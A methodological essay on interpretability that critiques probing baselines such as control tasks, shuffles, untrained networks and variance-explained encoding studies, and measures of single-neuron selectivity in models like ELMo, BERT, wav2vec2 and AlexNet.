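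The real and control tasks can differ in difficulty, so a selectivity of zero is not a natural null value. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, as "black" depends on "car" in "a black car". For the control task, they assigned each word type one of three rules: point to itself, to the first word in the sentence or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, for a selectivity of −0.7. The three fixed rules may be easier to learn than English syntax, so this negative score does not show that ELMo's activations lack information about grammatical structure. Hewitt and Liang acknowledged that one might prefer the more accurate probe to the more selective one on this task.

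Selectivity also changed Hewitt and Liang's view of ELMo's two layers. Earlier studies had found that the first layer was better than the second for parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang compared both layers with an untrained network of the same type that received ELMo's trained word vectors as input. All scores are for linear probes.

| Activations | Real tags | Arbitrary tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
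| Untrained layers | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

Probes on layer 1 are more accurate, but probes on layer 2 are more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that layer 1 is closer to the word vectors, so a probe there can more easily identify the word and use it as a clue to the tag. A probe on layer 2 is only slightly more accurate than one on the untrained layers, but they argue that layer 2 has still learned something about parts of speech, because its probe has less information about word identity to use.

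However, layer 2 is more selective only because accuracy falls by 6.0 points on the arbitrary tags and by 0.6 points on the real ones. A layer can therefore gain selectivity by retaining less information about word identity, without becoming more informative about parts of speech. In the terms of Pohl and colleagues, the comparison between layers reflects invariance to word identity more than sensitivity to part of speech.

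### Objections to control tasks

The strongest critics of control tasks think these tasks penalise probes for something they ought to do. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* points out that the best possible probe for a control task is a lookup table, so a researcher who maximises selectivity will pick probes that are bad at looking up the labels of words. But knowing a language partly means knowing its words, including that "dog" is almost always a noun.

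The two sides also disagree about the errors of unselective probes. Hewitt and Liang noticed that their neural network probe often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, where the corpus has a singular one. They suspect that the probe found signs of plurality and of a proper name separately and combined them itself. The critics reply that the more accurate probe must mislead less often overall. That argument is weak for the two probes compared here, because their accuracies are 97.3% and 97.2%.

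The paper's alternative is to leave the labels alone and degrade the activation. A control function c replaces the activation R with something less informative, such as a fixed vector for the word. The gain is the information about the tag T that this replacement loses:

gain = I(T;R) − I(T;c(R)) = H(T|c(R)) − H(T|R)

To estimate it, the researcher trains one probe on the activations and another on the replacements, then subtracts the first probe's log loss from the second's. The paper does this for BERT in eleven languages with two kinds of word vector. One kind comes from fastText, a system that learns a fixed vector for each word from a large body of text. The other starts at random and is trained only on the probe's training data. In English, the entropy of the tags is 3.61 bits. The probe on BERT leaves 0.23 bits of uncertainty, the one on fastText 0.39 and the one on the initially random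 vectors 0.64. BERT's gain is therefore 0.16 or 0.41 bits, depending on the baseline.

In Finnish, the estimated gain is 0.54 bits over the initially random vectors but −0.06 bits over fastText. A true gain can't be negative, since the word is recoverable from the activation, so the negative estimate must come from probes that fit BERT's activations less well than fastText's vectors. For parts of speech, gains over fastText were positive in only five of the eleven languages, and the largest was 8.8% of the entropy. Grammatical dependency labels rely more on context, and BERT's gain on them was positive in every language, from 1.2% in Turkish to 12.2% in English. Parts of speech are thus a poor test of what a network adds to its words, because the words alone determine most of them.

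Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, argue that this dispute matters less than it seems. If both criteria use log loss, each equals the information it is meant to estimate minus an error. That error depends on how closely the probes fit the true probabilities in the real and control conditions. Under ideal randomisation, the two criteria's errors differ only by a constant, so both criteria should choose the same probe.

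The proof assumes that the arbitrary labels are independent of the activations. But each of Hewitt and Liang's labels depends on the word, and the activation encodes the word's identity, so a linear probe can predict 71.2% of the labels. The proof also assumes that the control function removes all information about the tag, but fastText's vectors keep most of that information. With fully random controls, both criteria would measure the total information about the tag, and neither would correct for word identity.

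Their experiments don't show much agreement between selectivity and gain either. Over more than 10,000 settings of the probe and its training, the rank correlation between the two was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. Zhu and Rudzicz describe the criteria as highly correlated because the accuracy and log-loss versions of a single criterion agree no better, with correlations of 0.06 to 0.18. But a rank correlation of 0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the variance in ranks. These results more naturally suggest that accuracy and log loss also rank probes very differently, and that a researcher who selects a probe by one of these criteria should say which.

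A further objection is to Hewitt and Liang's claim that only the probe itself can learn a control task, which uses arbitrary labels. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this claim in *Probing via Prompting* on GPT-2, a small language model, and on a copy with random weights. They used a logistic regression probe, a neural network probe and their own method, which trains no separate probe. Their method gives the model a trained prefix of 200 artificial tokens, followed by the sentence and the word to label, and takes the most probable next token as the answer.

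On arbitrary tags, the three methods scored 48.8%, 69.6% and 74.5% with the trained GPT-2, but only 35.8%, 45.7% and 7.7% with the random one. The gap shows that these scores depend on the activations as well as the probe. The probe has to learn the arbitrary pairings itself, but the trained network's activations make it easier to tell the words apart. Subtracting the control score therefore removes some credit that belongs to the activations.

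Changing the baseline reversed the ranking of the methods. The table gives each method's accuracy on real tags with the trained GPT-2 and how many percentage points that accuracy is above each of three baselines.

| Method | Accuracy | Lead over always guessing the commonest tag | Lead over arbitrary tags (selectivity) | Lead over the random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 89.6% | 77.0 | 40.8 | 50.7 |
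| Neural network probe | 94.0% | 81.4 | 24.4 | 46.1 |
| Prompting | 94.3% | 81.7 | 19.8 | 81.1 |

Prompting is the least selective method, yet it has by far the largest lead over the random network. Li and colleagues give more weight to the second result and conclude that prompting learns little on its own. That may be too generous to prompting, because the prefix can affect the answer only through GPT-2's layers, and it can hardly influence them when they are random. Its failure with the random network may show only that it needs a trained one.

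Researchers still routinely check selectivity. Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023), in *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, report 96% accuracy on parts of speech for RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, and 63% on arbitrary tags. They describe the resulting selectivity of 33 points as in line with values that others have accepted. But their tagset has 17 tags instead of 45, and selectivity also depends on the corpus, the network and how many test words are missing from the training data. They also trained on the arbitrary tags for only as many steps as the real tags had needed, which could raise selectivity if memorising takes longer. A selectivity of 33 points is good evidence that this probe does more than memorise, but it can't serve as a general threshold.

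### Plain shuffling

Unlike a control task, a plain shuffle breaks every link between a word and its label, so it gives a much lower baseline and rules out much less. Lee and Vijayan (2026) relied mainly on a shuffle to check their R² values in *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*. They gave six language models prompts with five worked examples, such as countries and their capitals, followed by a question. They projected the activations for each query, separator and answer onto 30 principal components. For each component and layer, they used 1,000 examples to predict the answer's value from those of the query and the separator.

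The average of the three highest R² values lay between 0.65 and 0.99, depending on the model and task. Shuffling the answers reduced this average to 0.01 or 0.02. One can calculate nearly the same baseline without an experiment. With two predictors and 1,000 examples, the expected R² for unrelated values is 0.002. A model with 32 layers has 960 combinations of layer and component, and the highest R² from 960 independent attempts should be about 0.014.

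The shuffle shows only that the answer's value is related to something in its own example. The query, separator and answer of an example are next to each other in the prompt. If a component rises steadily through the prompt, all three values will rise together, and R² will be high even if the component has no connection with capitals. Shuffling destroys this relation too. Lee and Vijayan also replaced the answers with neutral tokens from the same prompt, such as line breaks, and R² again fell to nearly 0. This makes it less likely that a shared prompt explains the result, but the neutral tokens did not have to come from the same place in the prompt as the answers. Shuffling answers only among examples in the same position, such as the third pair of each prompt, would directly test whether position explains the result.

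### What the word already reveals

A researcher who knows which variable might explain a probe's accuracy can control for it in the probe itself. For parts of speech, the obvious variable is the identity of the word. The usual approach compares a probe on the activations with a probe on the word vectors, but this can hide what the activations add.

Consider an invented language in which 90% of tokens have only one possible tag and 10% are ambiguous, like "walk" in English. A probe given only the word tags all of the first group and 60% of the second correctly, for an accuracy of 96%. Suppose a layer contains the correct tag for ambiguous tokens and no information about the others. A probe on this layer tags all the ambiguous tokens and, say, 20% of the rest correctly, for an accuracy of 28%. The usual comparison gives 28 − 96 = −68 points, even though the layer contains the correct tag in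 exactly the cases where the word alone doesn't determine it.

*Conditional probing* avoids the problem by giving the word vector B to both probes:

conditional score = performance on (B and activation) − performance on (B alone)

In the example this is 100 − 96 = 4 points. With log loss as the measure of performance, the score estimates the usable information that the activation adds to the baseline:

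I_V(activation → label | B) = H_V(label | B) − H_V(label | B, activation)

The method gives a better answer to the question about ELMo's layers. For coarse parts of speech, the usual comparison gives layer 1 a lead of 0.20 bits over the word vectors and layer 2 a lead of 0.16. The conditional scores are 0.22 and 0.20, so layer 1's advantage over layer 2 halves once both probes have the word. This fits Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that word identity had favoured layer 1. But layer 1 still scores slightly higher, whereas selectivity ranks layer 2 higher. For grammatical dependency labels, the difference between the layers shrinks from 0.18 to 0.13 bits. In RoBERTa, conditional scores showed that the part-of-speech information that faded in later layers was mainly information already available from the word. For sentiment and named entities, conditioning didn't change the pattern across layers.

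The baseline B can be any variable that the researcher has measured, such as the length of a review or its number of exclamation marks. A positive score doesn't prove that the activation contains information beyond B. If B consists of two properties whose agreement determines the label, a linear probe can't predict the label from B, as with the two neurons in the earlier example. An activation that contains the product of the two properties would then have a conditional score of a full bit, even though B already determines the label. That score is fair for a claim about what the network has computed, but a researcher who claims that the network has information from some other source should also try a flexible probe on B.

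### Untrained networks

To test whether the score depends on training, which none of these controls does, researchers run the same analysis on a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* found apparent sentiment signals in a randomised BERT and turns this comparison into a formal test. The test works like a permutation test, except that each run draws new random weights instead of shuffling the labels. Each experiment used 100 random networks.

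The paper's first experiment used 1,000 film reviews and a linear probe on the average activation of each review. Every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. The trained network's advantage trended upward in later layers. On part-of-speech tags for 500 sentences, only the middle layers were significantly better than random networks, and the effect sizes were much smaller than when the baseline was guessing the most common tag.

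The third experiment used Pythia-160M, a much smaller model than Gurnee and Tegmark's, to repeat their test for the coordinates of places. Here the random networks kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. A linear probe on the embeddings alone had an R² of about 0.45. Random layers reduced it to about 0.38 by the end of the network. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the advantage was clearly significant in the final layers.

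Random networks do so well because random weights mix the input without erasing it. Even if the embeddings are random too, each word, such as "wonderful" or "dreadful", enters the network as its own fixed vector. Each layer of a language model adds its output to its input, so much of that vector survives. Averaging the activations over a review therefore gives an approximate count of its words, from which a linear probe can learn that "wonderful" predicts a positive review, even if nothing in the network distinguishes praise from blame.

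Beating chance therefore shows that the label is predictable from the activations, which is a claim about sensitivity and is also true of the untrained network. Beating an untrained network supports the further claim that training made the label easier to predict. A trained network that fails to do so may still hold plenty of information about the concept. With 1,000 reviews, the comparison could also miss a real but modest improvement.

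A comparison with untrained layers also needs a task that leaves room for improvement. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, ELMo's first layer beat the untrained layers by 0.9 points on parts of speech but by 9.8 points on grammatical dependencies (89.7% against 79.9%, using a probe that scores pairs of words with a single weight matrix). Untrained layers help less with dependencies because a word's dependencies can't be determined from the word alone.

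The baseline also depends on what the researcher randomises. Probes reached 96.3% accuracy on parts of speech using untrained layers on top of ELMo's trained word vectors, but at most 47.9% using the fully random GPT-2. The studies also used different data and probes, but trained word vectors probably explain much of the gap. Keeping the trained embeddings isolates what the later layers learned, while resetting them tests the whole network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists another option, which is to rotate the activations at random. This is useful for claims about single neurons, because it spreads each neuron's values over all the others. But a least-squares or ridge probe can rotate its weights to match and will get exactly the same score, so random rotation doesn't work as a baseline for those probes.

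### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Untrained networks are also a problem for methods that don't start from a concept label. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with versions whose weights they had randomised, either including or excluding the embeddings, and with the models before any training. As a further control, they fed the trained models a new random vector for every token, even when a word was repeated.

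Heap and colleagues scored 100 features from each autoencoder using a common automatic procedure. A large language model receives texts on which a feature is active and generates an explanation, such as "words for colours". It then receives texts with some tokens marked and uses the explanation to predict whether the marked tokens activate the feature. These predictions give an AUC for each feature.

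In the largest model, the curves for the trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the control with random inputs stayed near chance. In the smallest model, randomised networks scored lower, so the overlap seems to grow with model size. Standard measures of how well the autoencoder reconstructs the activations were also broadly similar for trained and randomised networks. Randomised weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones gave results closer to the trained model's than the original starting weights did, which suggests some of the similarity depends on the scale of the weights.

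The control with random inputs shows that the score measures a consistent relation between the feature and the text, but that relation can be very simple. Heap and colleagues also used entropy to measure how a feature's activation was spread over different tokens in the texts that activated it most. Entropy rose in later layers of trained models, but in randomised models it was usually lower and did not rise in this way, so many of their features responded to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks preserve, or perhaps amplify, structure already present in text, but they do not determine which.

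A high score supports the claim that someone can describe when a feature is active. The claim that the network learned a concept is stronger if the feature responds to many different words with a common meaning, and if comparable features are rare in a randomised network. An average over 100 features doesn't show whether any one of them represents a concept, because it can hide a few abstract features among many that track single tokens.

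### Difference, ratio or standardised gap

Once the score and the baseline are known, the researcher has to decide how to express the gap. The English part-of-speech results for BERT give three quite different impressions. BERT's gain over fastText is 0.16 bits. This is 4.4% of the total entropy of the tags, but 41% of the 0.39 bits of uncertainty that fastText leaves. The first percentage suits a claim about how much of the concept depends on the network, and the second a claim about how well the network resolves what the words leave open. Accuracy near the ceiling behaves similarly. ELMo's lead of 0.9 points over its untrained counterpart looks negligible, but it removes 24% of the remaining errors:

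share of remaining error removed = (score − baseline) / (perfect score − baseline)

This ratio is sensible as long as a perfect score is attainable. If annotators disagree about 2% of the tags, the denominator should be smaller.

Dividing the score by the baseline is rarely useful. In Lee and Vijayan's results, an R² of 0.65 against a baseline of 0.01 gives a ratio of 65, while an R² of 0.99 against 0.02 gives about 50. The ratio therefore makes the weaker relation look stronger. It is also meaningless if the baseline is zero or negative, as it often is for held-out R².

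A standardised gap divides the difference by the standard deviation of the baseline scores:

Z = (score − mean baseline score) / SD of baseline scores

The meaning of Z depends on what makes the baseline vary. If the baseline comes from shuffled labels, Z grows with the amount of data. A probe with 55% accuracy on balanced reviews has a Z of 1 with 100 test reviews and 10 with 10,000, so Z is closer to a p-value than to an effect size. If the baseline comes from random networks, the SD levels off at the true spread between them as the data grows. Z then measures how unusual the trained network is among untrained ones, but it can still be very large when the gap is small. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a Z of about 25 for place coordinates in the final layers. That would be a gap of 0.05 in R² if the random networks had an SD of 0.002, and a gap of 0.25 if they had an SD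 of 0.01.

The plain difference, in points or bits, is therefore the best default, as long as the score and baseline appear beside it so that readers can calculate the other versions. Both probes usually make predictions for the same sentences, so resampling those sentences together gives a narrower uncertainty interval for the difference than treating the two scores as independent. The baseline score also depends on the draw of arbitrary tags or random weights, and a selectivity based on one draw of tags doesn't account for that variation.

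## Encoding studies, which predict activations from the concept

Decoding scores for two concepts don't show which one accounts for more of an activation. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on wav2vec2, a speech model that computes 768 numbers for each short frame of audio. Balanced accuracy at the best layer was 94.5% for the speaker's identity and 70.3% for the phone, the speech sound that the frame belongs to. The tasks differ in difficulty and number of classes, so the gap doesn't mean that speakers affect the activations more than phones do. To compare the two, Shen and colleagues predicted the activations from the labels instead.

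### The reversed regression

If the only predictor in an encoding regression is a binary label such as sentiment, the prediction for each favourable review is the average activation of favourable reviews. The R² for the whole activation adds up the squared errors of all units before dividing:

R² = 1 − (squared errors, summed over units) / (squared distances from the mean, summed over units)

The R² pooled across units is an average of the units' separate R² values, weighted by each unit's share of the total variance, so units that vary more count for more.

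This R² is only a lower bound on specificity, and Pohl and colleagues warn that variance ignores the shape of a distribution. Suppose a unit is always 0 for unfavourable reviews, and either +1 or −1 with equal probability for favourable ones. Its average is 0 in both cases, so R² is 0, even though the unit's value identifies the sentiment.

Properties of text are correlated, so researchers usually include several sets of features and then leave one out. A concept's unique contribution is the resulting rise in unexplained variance, which is 1 − R²:

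unique contribution = (1 − R² without the concept) − (1 − R² with all features)

Suppose all features together leave 70% of the variance unexplained, and this rises to 72% without grammar labels, 78% without word meanings and 90% without either. The unique contributions are 2 points for grammar and 8 for word meanings, but removing both raises the unexplained variance by 20 points. Either set can predict the other 10 points, so they don't count towards either unique contribution. A small unique contribution can therefore mean that the activations have little to do with grammar, or that grammar overlaps with the other features. Dividing grammar's 2 points by the 72% that the other features leave unexplained gives 2.8%. That figure is closer to what Pohl and colleagues call conditional specificity, which also leaves out the variability that other features account for.

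### Speakers and phones in speech models

Shen and colleagues used about 230,000 frames from LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks, and five sets of features:

- acoustics: 25 measurements, such as pitch and loudness
- phonetics: the probability of each phone at that moment
- speaker: one column for each speaker
- syntax: properties such as part of speech and depth in the sentence's grammatical tree
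- lexicon: a fastText vector of 100 numbers for the word

The study fitted a ridge regression to all five sets of predictors, then refitted it without one or two of the sets, choosing the penalty by cross-validation each time. It calculated the unexplained variance on a held-out fifth of the data. Shuffling a set instead of removing it gave almost the same results, so the rise in unexplained variance doesn't come from having fewer predictors.

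In the base version of wav2vec2, trained only on unlabelled audio, acoustics contributed more than speaker identity at every layer, including layer 12, where the probe identified speakers with 94.5% accuracy. Phonetics also contributed more than speaker identity. The size of the sets can't explain this, because the speaker set had roughly ten times as many columns as the acoustic one. In a version tuned for speech recognition, speaker identity contributed even less, and phonetics contributed more in the upper layers.

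The most striking results came from a version that Shen and colleagues tuned to identify speakers. From about layer 7 upwards, leaving acoustics or phonetics out of the regression made almost no difference to the unexplained variance, while leaving out speaker identity raised it to nearly 100%. Yet a linear probe could still recognise phones in those layers more accurately than always guessing the most common phone. Shen and colleagues describe the top layers as almost exclusively dedicated to speaker identity, "to the exclusion of any other information". Their regression supports the claim of near-exclusive dedication if it refers to variance, but their own decoding result contradicts the quoted phrase, because the layers still contain information about phones.

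Speaker tuning doesn't always have this effect. Another speaker-tuned version of wav2vec2, trained on different recordings, hardly differed from the base model. The first version was tuned on the same 100 hours of recordings that were then analysed, which could exaggerate the separation between speakers.

Shen and colleagues also compared syntax with the lexicon, in BERT as well as in the speech models. The lexicon contributed more in every model, but part of its lead comes from the size of its feature set. In the base model, compressing the fastText vectors from 100 numbers to 25 cut the lexicon's contribution to about 57% of its original size, and compressing them to 10 cut it to about 29%. Longer vectors predicted more even on held-out data, so overfitting doesn't explain the difference. Shen and colleagues therefore trust comparisons of one feature set across models more than rankings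 of different feature sets within a model.

Syntax contributed independently in every model, and Shen and colleagues conclude that the models encode syntax beyond what the lexicon can explain. That conclusion depends on how well fastText vectors represent words. A linear classifier correctly predicted a word's part of speech from its vector only 62.8% of the time, although most words have one usual part of speech. Some of the apparent contribution of syntax may therefore be information about the word that a linear regression could not extract from its vector. The regression would also miss any nonlinear relation between the features and the activations. Because the study is observational, it can't show whether the models use any of these features.

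### Easy to decode, but almost none of the variance

Phones can be decodable and still explain almost none of the variance. Suppose an activation has 1,000 dimensions, each with independent noise of variance 1. A concept present in half of the inputs adds 3 to one dimension when present and subtracts 3 when absent. A probe that thresholds this dimension at zero is right 99.9% of the time.

The concept adds 3², or 9, to the variance of its dimension, so it explains 9 of the total 1,000 + 9, or 0.9%. If the noise in one of the other dimensions had a variance of 9,000 instead of 1, the concept's share would fall to 9/10,008, or 0.09%. The probe's accuracy would stay the same because it doesn't use that dimension. Something similar could have happened in the speaker-tuned model. If tuning pushed the speakers' average activations far apart, the share of variance due to phones would shrink even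 if the distances between phones stayed the same.

The dominant dimension also makes the share of variance explained harder to distinguish from chance. Without that dimension, a shuffled label for 5,000 inputs explains about 0.02% of the variance, as expected, with little variation between shuffles. When the dimension is included, about one shuffle in twenty explains more than 0.07%, because the shuffled label happens to correlate slightly with it. Even a concept that a probe detects almost perfectly would then be hard to distinguish from a shuffled label by this measure.

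Standardising the dimensions (dividing each by its standard deviation) removes this problem but creates another. Every dimension then has a variance of 1, so R² becomes a plain average over dimensions. The concept explains 90% of the variance in one dimension and none in the other 999, for an average of 0.09%. The table compares this with a case in which the concept shifts all 1,000 dimensions by 3/√1,000 each, instead of one dimension by 3.

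| Activation | Decoding accuracy | Share of variance, raw | Share of variance, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept in one dimension | 99.9% | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| Same, with an unrelated dimension of variance 9,000 | 99.9% | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| Concept spread over all dimensions | 99.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

The standardised share is the same with and without the dominant dimension, but it is ten times higher when the concept is spread across neurons. The spread-out version is only a rotation of the original, and a linear probe can decode the concept equally well from both. The standardised share therefore measures how widely the concept is distributed over neurons as well as how strong it is.

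Whitening goes further by rescaling the activations along their principal components so that they have the same variance in every direction. The share is then 0.09% in all three rows. But after whitening, the share for a single concept always equals the R² of a linear probe divided by the number of dimensions (here 0.90/1,000), so it adds no information beyond the decoding score.

### Dominant dimensions in transformers

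The dimension with a variance of 9,000 held about 90% of the total, and variance is at least as concentrated in many language models. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) examined the middle layers of ten models. The first principal component, the direction in which activations vary most, held from 70% of the variance (Gemma-2-9B) to 99.9% (Qwen-2.5-7B). A small number of extremely large values, known as massive activations, cause this concentration. They occur in a few dimensions and at a few token positions.

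If a concept is unrelated to the first component, its share of the total variance is its share of the remaining variance multiplied by 1 − w₁, where w₁ is the first component's share of the total. Such a concept that explained 10% of the remaining variance would explain 3% of the total in Gemma-2-9B but about 0.01% in Qwen-2.5-7B, so raw shares can't be compared between models. A high share of the total variance can also be misleading. Delisle and Tan's sparse autoencoders for Qwen explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained.

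Leaving out the first token of each text sometimes keeps one component from dominating the variance. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced the first component's share from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen the share was still 99.7%. Scaling every activation to the same length doesn't make the variance even. When Lee and Vijayan did this, their 30 principal components, out of roughly 5,000 dimensions, still accounted for 40–90% of the variance.

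It is less clear whether the dominant dimensions matter to the models. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) found that one to five dimensions dominated the cosine similarity between activations in four older models, including BERT and GPT-2. These dimensions mostly responded to full stops and the first position in the text. Setting them to zero in the final layer of GPT-2 hardly changed the model's predictions. After standardisation, the similarities between words agreed better with human judgements in almost every layer, so the dominant dimensions had been hiding information about meaning.

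Other evidence suggests that massive activations have a function. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) studies small models that have a separate, protected channel for their output. The large values reappeared inside that channel, and making it sparse made them larger. Delisle and Tan also cite work in which removing the weights that produce massive activations severely damaged a model. It therefore seems best to report a concept's share both with and without the first component. The share without it is easier to compare across models, but it leaves out something the model may need.

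### Variance and importance

To test whether variance measures importance, researchers need networks where they already know each concept's importance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained networks to output several unrelated features of an input separately in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024). In one experiment, the input was a list of 32 binary values. The easy output copied one value, and the hard output indicated whether an odd number of four others were 1. The network learned both perfectly and computed both from weighted sums of the final hidden layer. A follow-up paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports that the easy feature nevertheless explained over 50% of the variance in that layer, while the hard one explained only about 5%.

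The difference had two main causes. Networks learn easy features earlier, and features learned earlier tend to account for more variance. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Networks can also compute a hard feature in several ways, and its label may not capture the intermediate steps. To allow for this, Lampinen and colleagues replaced the hard label with a separate label for each possible pattern of the four inputs, so that the regression could capture any function of them. The gap disappeared only when they used these labels and also trained the hard feature first. An encoding regression that uses only the final label can therefore miss much of the variance that comes from computing a complex concept.

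Rare features also explained less variance. Features present in 10% of the inputs explained less than equally difficult ones present in 50%, which Lampinen and colleagues attribute to rare features getting fewer training updates and being learned later. But a low base rate also reduces the variance explained directly, as it does with r². If the average activations with and without a concept are a distance D apart, the concept explains a variance of

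p(1 − p) × D²

where p is its base rate. At the same distance, a concept with a base rate of 10% explains only 36% as much variance as one with a base rate of 50%, and a concept with a base rate of 1% explains only 4% as much. The number of possible values mattered as well. In transformers trained on sentences from an artificial grammar, the identity of a noun explained more variance near the output than whether it was singular or plural.

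Simple features did not always dominate. In some image classifiers, shape explained more variance than colour, although colour was easier to learn. With one common training method, small networks slightly favoured the hard feature. Multiplying a complex concept's share by a fixed factor therefore cannot correct for complexity.

Lampinen and colleagues confirmed that the network used both features. For each feature, they calculated the difference between the average activations with and without it, then added or subtracted a multiple of that difference. This could reverse the easy output for every test input without affecting the hard one, and vice versa. Reversing the hard output took a smaller change, which fits the variances, because a balanced feature with a tenth of the variance has group averages only about a third as far apart (1/√10). So a concept's low share of the variance is not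 evidence that the network doesn't need it.

### The case for reporting variance anyway

Ignoring variance would not solve the problem. Lampinen and colleagues point out in their follow-up that a network with two outputs can use at most two dimensions of its last hidden layer, so the rest are irrelevant to its behaviour. A measure that gives every dimension equal weight, for example by standardising them, would mostly describe the irrelevant ones.

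Lampinen and colleagues also trained new classifiers on the activations of their trained networks, using labels that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one. Variance explained may therefore help predict which of several correlated concepts a new classifier will rely on, even though it doesn't show which ones the original network depends on.

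Shares of variance can also reveal a problem that a decoding score hides. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to tell true sentences, such as "The city of Paris is in France," from false ones. From layer 4 onwards, the probes separated new sentences of this kind almost perfectly, but in layers 4 to 10 they got negated sentences backwards, with an AUC near 0. At layer 7, a direction whose relation to truth flips when a sentence contains "not" explained about 38% of the truth-related variance, while a direction that tracks truth in both kinds of sentence explained about 10%. By the middle layers, the second direction explained more than the first and the probes also worked on negated sentences, but the AUC on ordinary sentences had been nearly perfect since layer 4.

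## Single neurons and features scored against a concept

A probe can combine thousands of neurons, so a concept can be easy to decode even if no single neuron tracks it. Calling one neuron "the dog neuron" is a stronger claim. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) interprets such a claim to mean that the neuron activates on all and only the texts that refer to the concept. A dog neuron would fail the "all" condition if it responded to poodles but no other dogs, and the "only" condition if it responded to every animal. In Pohl and colleagues' terms, the neuron needs both high sensitivity and high specificity.

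### Nine measures on ten texts

Suppose a researcher thinks that a unit stands for dogs and runs ten texts through the model.

| Texts | The unit's activations |
|---|---|
| Four that mention a dog | 10, 8, 4, 2 |
| Six that don't | 6, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Some measures need a threshold above which the unit counts as active. At a threshold of 5, this unit is active on three texts, two of which mention a dog. The last column below shows the scores when each text that doesn't mention a dog appears 100 times, which lowers the base rate from 40% to 0.7%.

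| Measure | Definition | Ten texts | Rare concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of active texts that contain the concept | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| Recall | Share of texts with the concept on which the unit is active | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.57 | 0.04 |
| Intersection over union | Active texts with the concept / texts that are active, have the concept or both | 0.40 | 0.02 |
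| Class selectivity index | (mean with concept − mean without) / (mean with + mean without) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Mean activation difference | Mean with concept − mean without | 5 | 5 |
| AUC | Chance that a text with the concept scores above one without | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| AUPRC | Average precision as the threshold falls to admit each text with the concept | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| r | Pearson's correlation with the 0/1 label | 0.68 | 0.18 |

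Four measures don't change because they don't depend on the relative size of the two groups. But in the larger set, 100 of the 102 texts that activate the unit don't mention a dog. The claim that the unit activates only on texts that mention a dog, if meant literally, needs a measure that falls as the share of activating texts that don't mention one rises.

The class selectivity index also depends on the zero point of the activations. Adding 1 to every activation lowers the index from 0.71 to 0.56, although the unit separates the texts as well as before. The mean activation difference depends on the unit's scale, so doubling every activation doubles it.

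Squaring r removes its sign but keeps the order of units by |r|. If three units correlate with dogs at 0.50, −0.60 and 0.30, their r² values are 0.25, 0.36 and 0.09, so the unit that is less active when a dog appears ranks first. The sign is arbitrary for a direction, because a researcher can reverse the direction. But if a neuron or sparse-autoencoder feature can't go below zero, a negative correlation contradicts the claim that it fires for dogs. Squaring can also reverse a comparison of averages. Two neurons with correlations of 0.10 and 0.70 have a lower mean r than two neurons that each have a correlation of 0.45, but a higher mean r² (0.25 against 0.20).

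### The monarch butterfly unit

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020), Gale, Martin and colleagues compared such measures on over 5,000 units of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. They used 721,536 photographs that AlexNet had classified correctly. One measure was the class selectivity index, which Morcos and colleagues had used in 2018. Another was precision among the 60 images that activate a unit most. Earlier researchers had called a unit an object detector if this precision exceeded 0.75.

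Of one unit's top 60 images, 59 show monarch butterflies, for a precision of 0.98, and the unit's class selectivity index for monarchs is 0.92. But those 59 images are only 5% of the 1,241 monarchs in the dataset, and another 72 monarchs don't activate the unit at all.

Lowering the threshold catches more monarchs but lets in many more other images. Gale and colleagues looked for the threshold with the highest informedness, which is recall plus the share of other images below the threshold, minus 1. The unit's maximum was high, at 0.82, but about 99% of the images above that threshold showed something else. Monarchs make up only 0.17% of the photographs, so if one in ten of the other images passes a threshold, that is about 72,000 images.

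The class selectivity index is high because it compares averages. A value of 0.92 requires only that the unit's average activation for monarchs be 24 times its average for all other images. The unit's activation is zero on nearly 600,000 images, which keeps the second average low even if many other images activate it. In one layer, 1,487 of 2,239 units had an index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9.

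Gale and colleagues also calculated the share of a class's images that activate a unit more than any image from another class does. No unit scored above 0.08. They concluded that precision and the class selectivity index are misleading and that AlexNet's hidden layers contain no object detectors. That seems right if a detector has to find most monarchs with few false alarms. The precision of 0.98 is still good evidence for the narrower claim that the unit's strongest activations are for monarchs.

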